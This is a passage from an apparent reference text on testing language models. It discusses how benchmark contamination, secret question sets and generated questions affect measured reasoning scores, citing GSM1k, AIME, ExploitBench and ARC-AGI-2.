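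Taken too far, this argument could excuse any failure, because a defender can always propose another hint or a better prompt. The argument is useful only if testers choose the help in advance and give it to both sides. The help should also explain the task without supplying the skill being tested. For the queue questions at the start of this reference, testers can fairly show that answers must be yes or no, but explaining that whoever is in front of Bob is also in front of everyone behind him gives away the rule.

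Examples can clarify a task, but a model might also copy a pattern from them. Lampinen checked for this by changing the structures and vocabulary in the examples, and the improvement remained. People who use a model rarely supply worked examples, so a company deciding whether to rely on it needs to know how it performs without them. Testing with and without examples shows whether a failure comes from misunderstanding the task or persists once the task is clear.

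### Questions that models have seen before

A sound test can become unreliable after publication when its questions end up in training data. This contamination usually hides flaws, but it can also create a false alarm. If it inflated the original score, a lower score on new questions may look like a failure of reasoning.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) measured how contamination affected GSM8K scores in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write more than 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, that matched the originals in features such as number of steps, size of answers and the share that people could solve. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K questions tended to show larger drops, but this relationship explained only about a third of the variation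 in the models' rankings. The best models of the time showed little or no drop, so contamination had not produced their high scores.

Matching the difficulty is the hard part, as the dispute over GSM-Symbolic showed. Shojaee and colleagues could compare models with human contestants on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Models did worse on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones, while humans did better. Harder questions would have lowered both sets of scores, so contamination of the older questions is a more likely explanation, though the researchers treat it as only a possibility.

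Newer evidence comes from OpenAI's tests of whether models can exploit software vulnerabilities. On ExploitBench, which uses older vulnerabilities, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. The company worried that the models might have seen these vulnerabilities, so it built a version from ones dating from June to August 2026, on which Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. Prior exposure may explain part of these falls, but the recent vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit, and it's unclear from OpenAI's figures how much each contributed. If a model trained before either set became public also did much worse on the newer one, difficulty would be the better explanation.

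Faulty questions can also help detect contamination, as happened with the MATH equation whose answer key omitted a solution. After cleaning a benchmark, a tester should therefore keep the questions with wrong answer keys in a separate file and check how often a new model reproduces the mistakes.

### Secret questions and freshly generated ones

Keeping questions secret is the most direct protection. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 contest in which 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries. The best entry scored 24% on a private set of puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the benchmark, so nobody could have raised that score by memorising published answers.

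Keeping test questions secret doesn't stop developers from practising on similar ones. OpenAI reported 95.0% for Astra on ARC-AGI-2 in September 2026. The contest ran under different conditions, so comparing the two figures doesn't measure progress precisely. Much of the gain surely comes from better models, but a private set can't show how much comes from training on puzzles of the same kind. The questions also aren't fully secret when a tester has to send them to a company's servers to test its model.

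The greater drawback of secret questions is that outsiders can't find mistakes in them. Vendrow and colleagues could correct GSM8K because its questions and answers were public, and Lawsen could spot the impossible river crossings because Apple's team had described its puzzles in full. If the questions had been secret, the false failures might have stayed in the record. A tester can reduce this risk by publishing a random sample and showing the rest to independent auditors. Google DeepMind, for instance, has published part of Humanity's First Exam, its collection of easy questions. Once a batch of questions is retired, the tester can publish all of it with the models' answers.

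Generating new questions for every test lets the tester publish the method and still use questions that no model has seen. Anyone can check the generator, and errors are easier to find there than in thousands of separate questions. But one error in a generator can spoil every question it produces, as the spinner program for the MATH problems showed.

If the program that generates a test's questions is published, developers can use it to make millions of practice questions. A model trained on them may also learn any regularity they share, such as the ordered list of names in the early queue program, even if none of the test questions are in the training data.

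Training on generated questions isn't always a problem. If a model learns the ordering rule from a million questions about queues and applies it everywhere, the training has removed the flaw. To check whether this has happened, the tester can write a second generator that tests the same rule in another form, such as the order in which trains arrive, and keep it private. Questions from the two generators should be equally easy for people and for models that have not trained on either. A model that does well on the public questions and badly on the private ones has probably learned something specific to the public questions instead of the rule.
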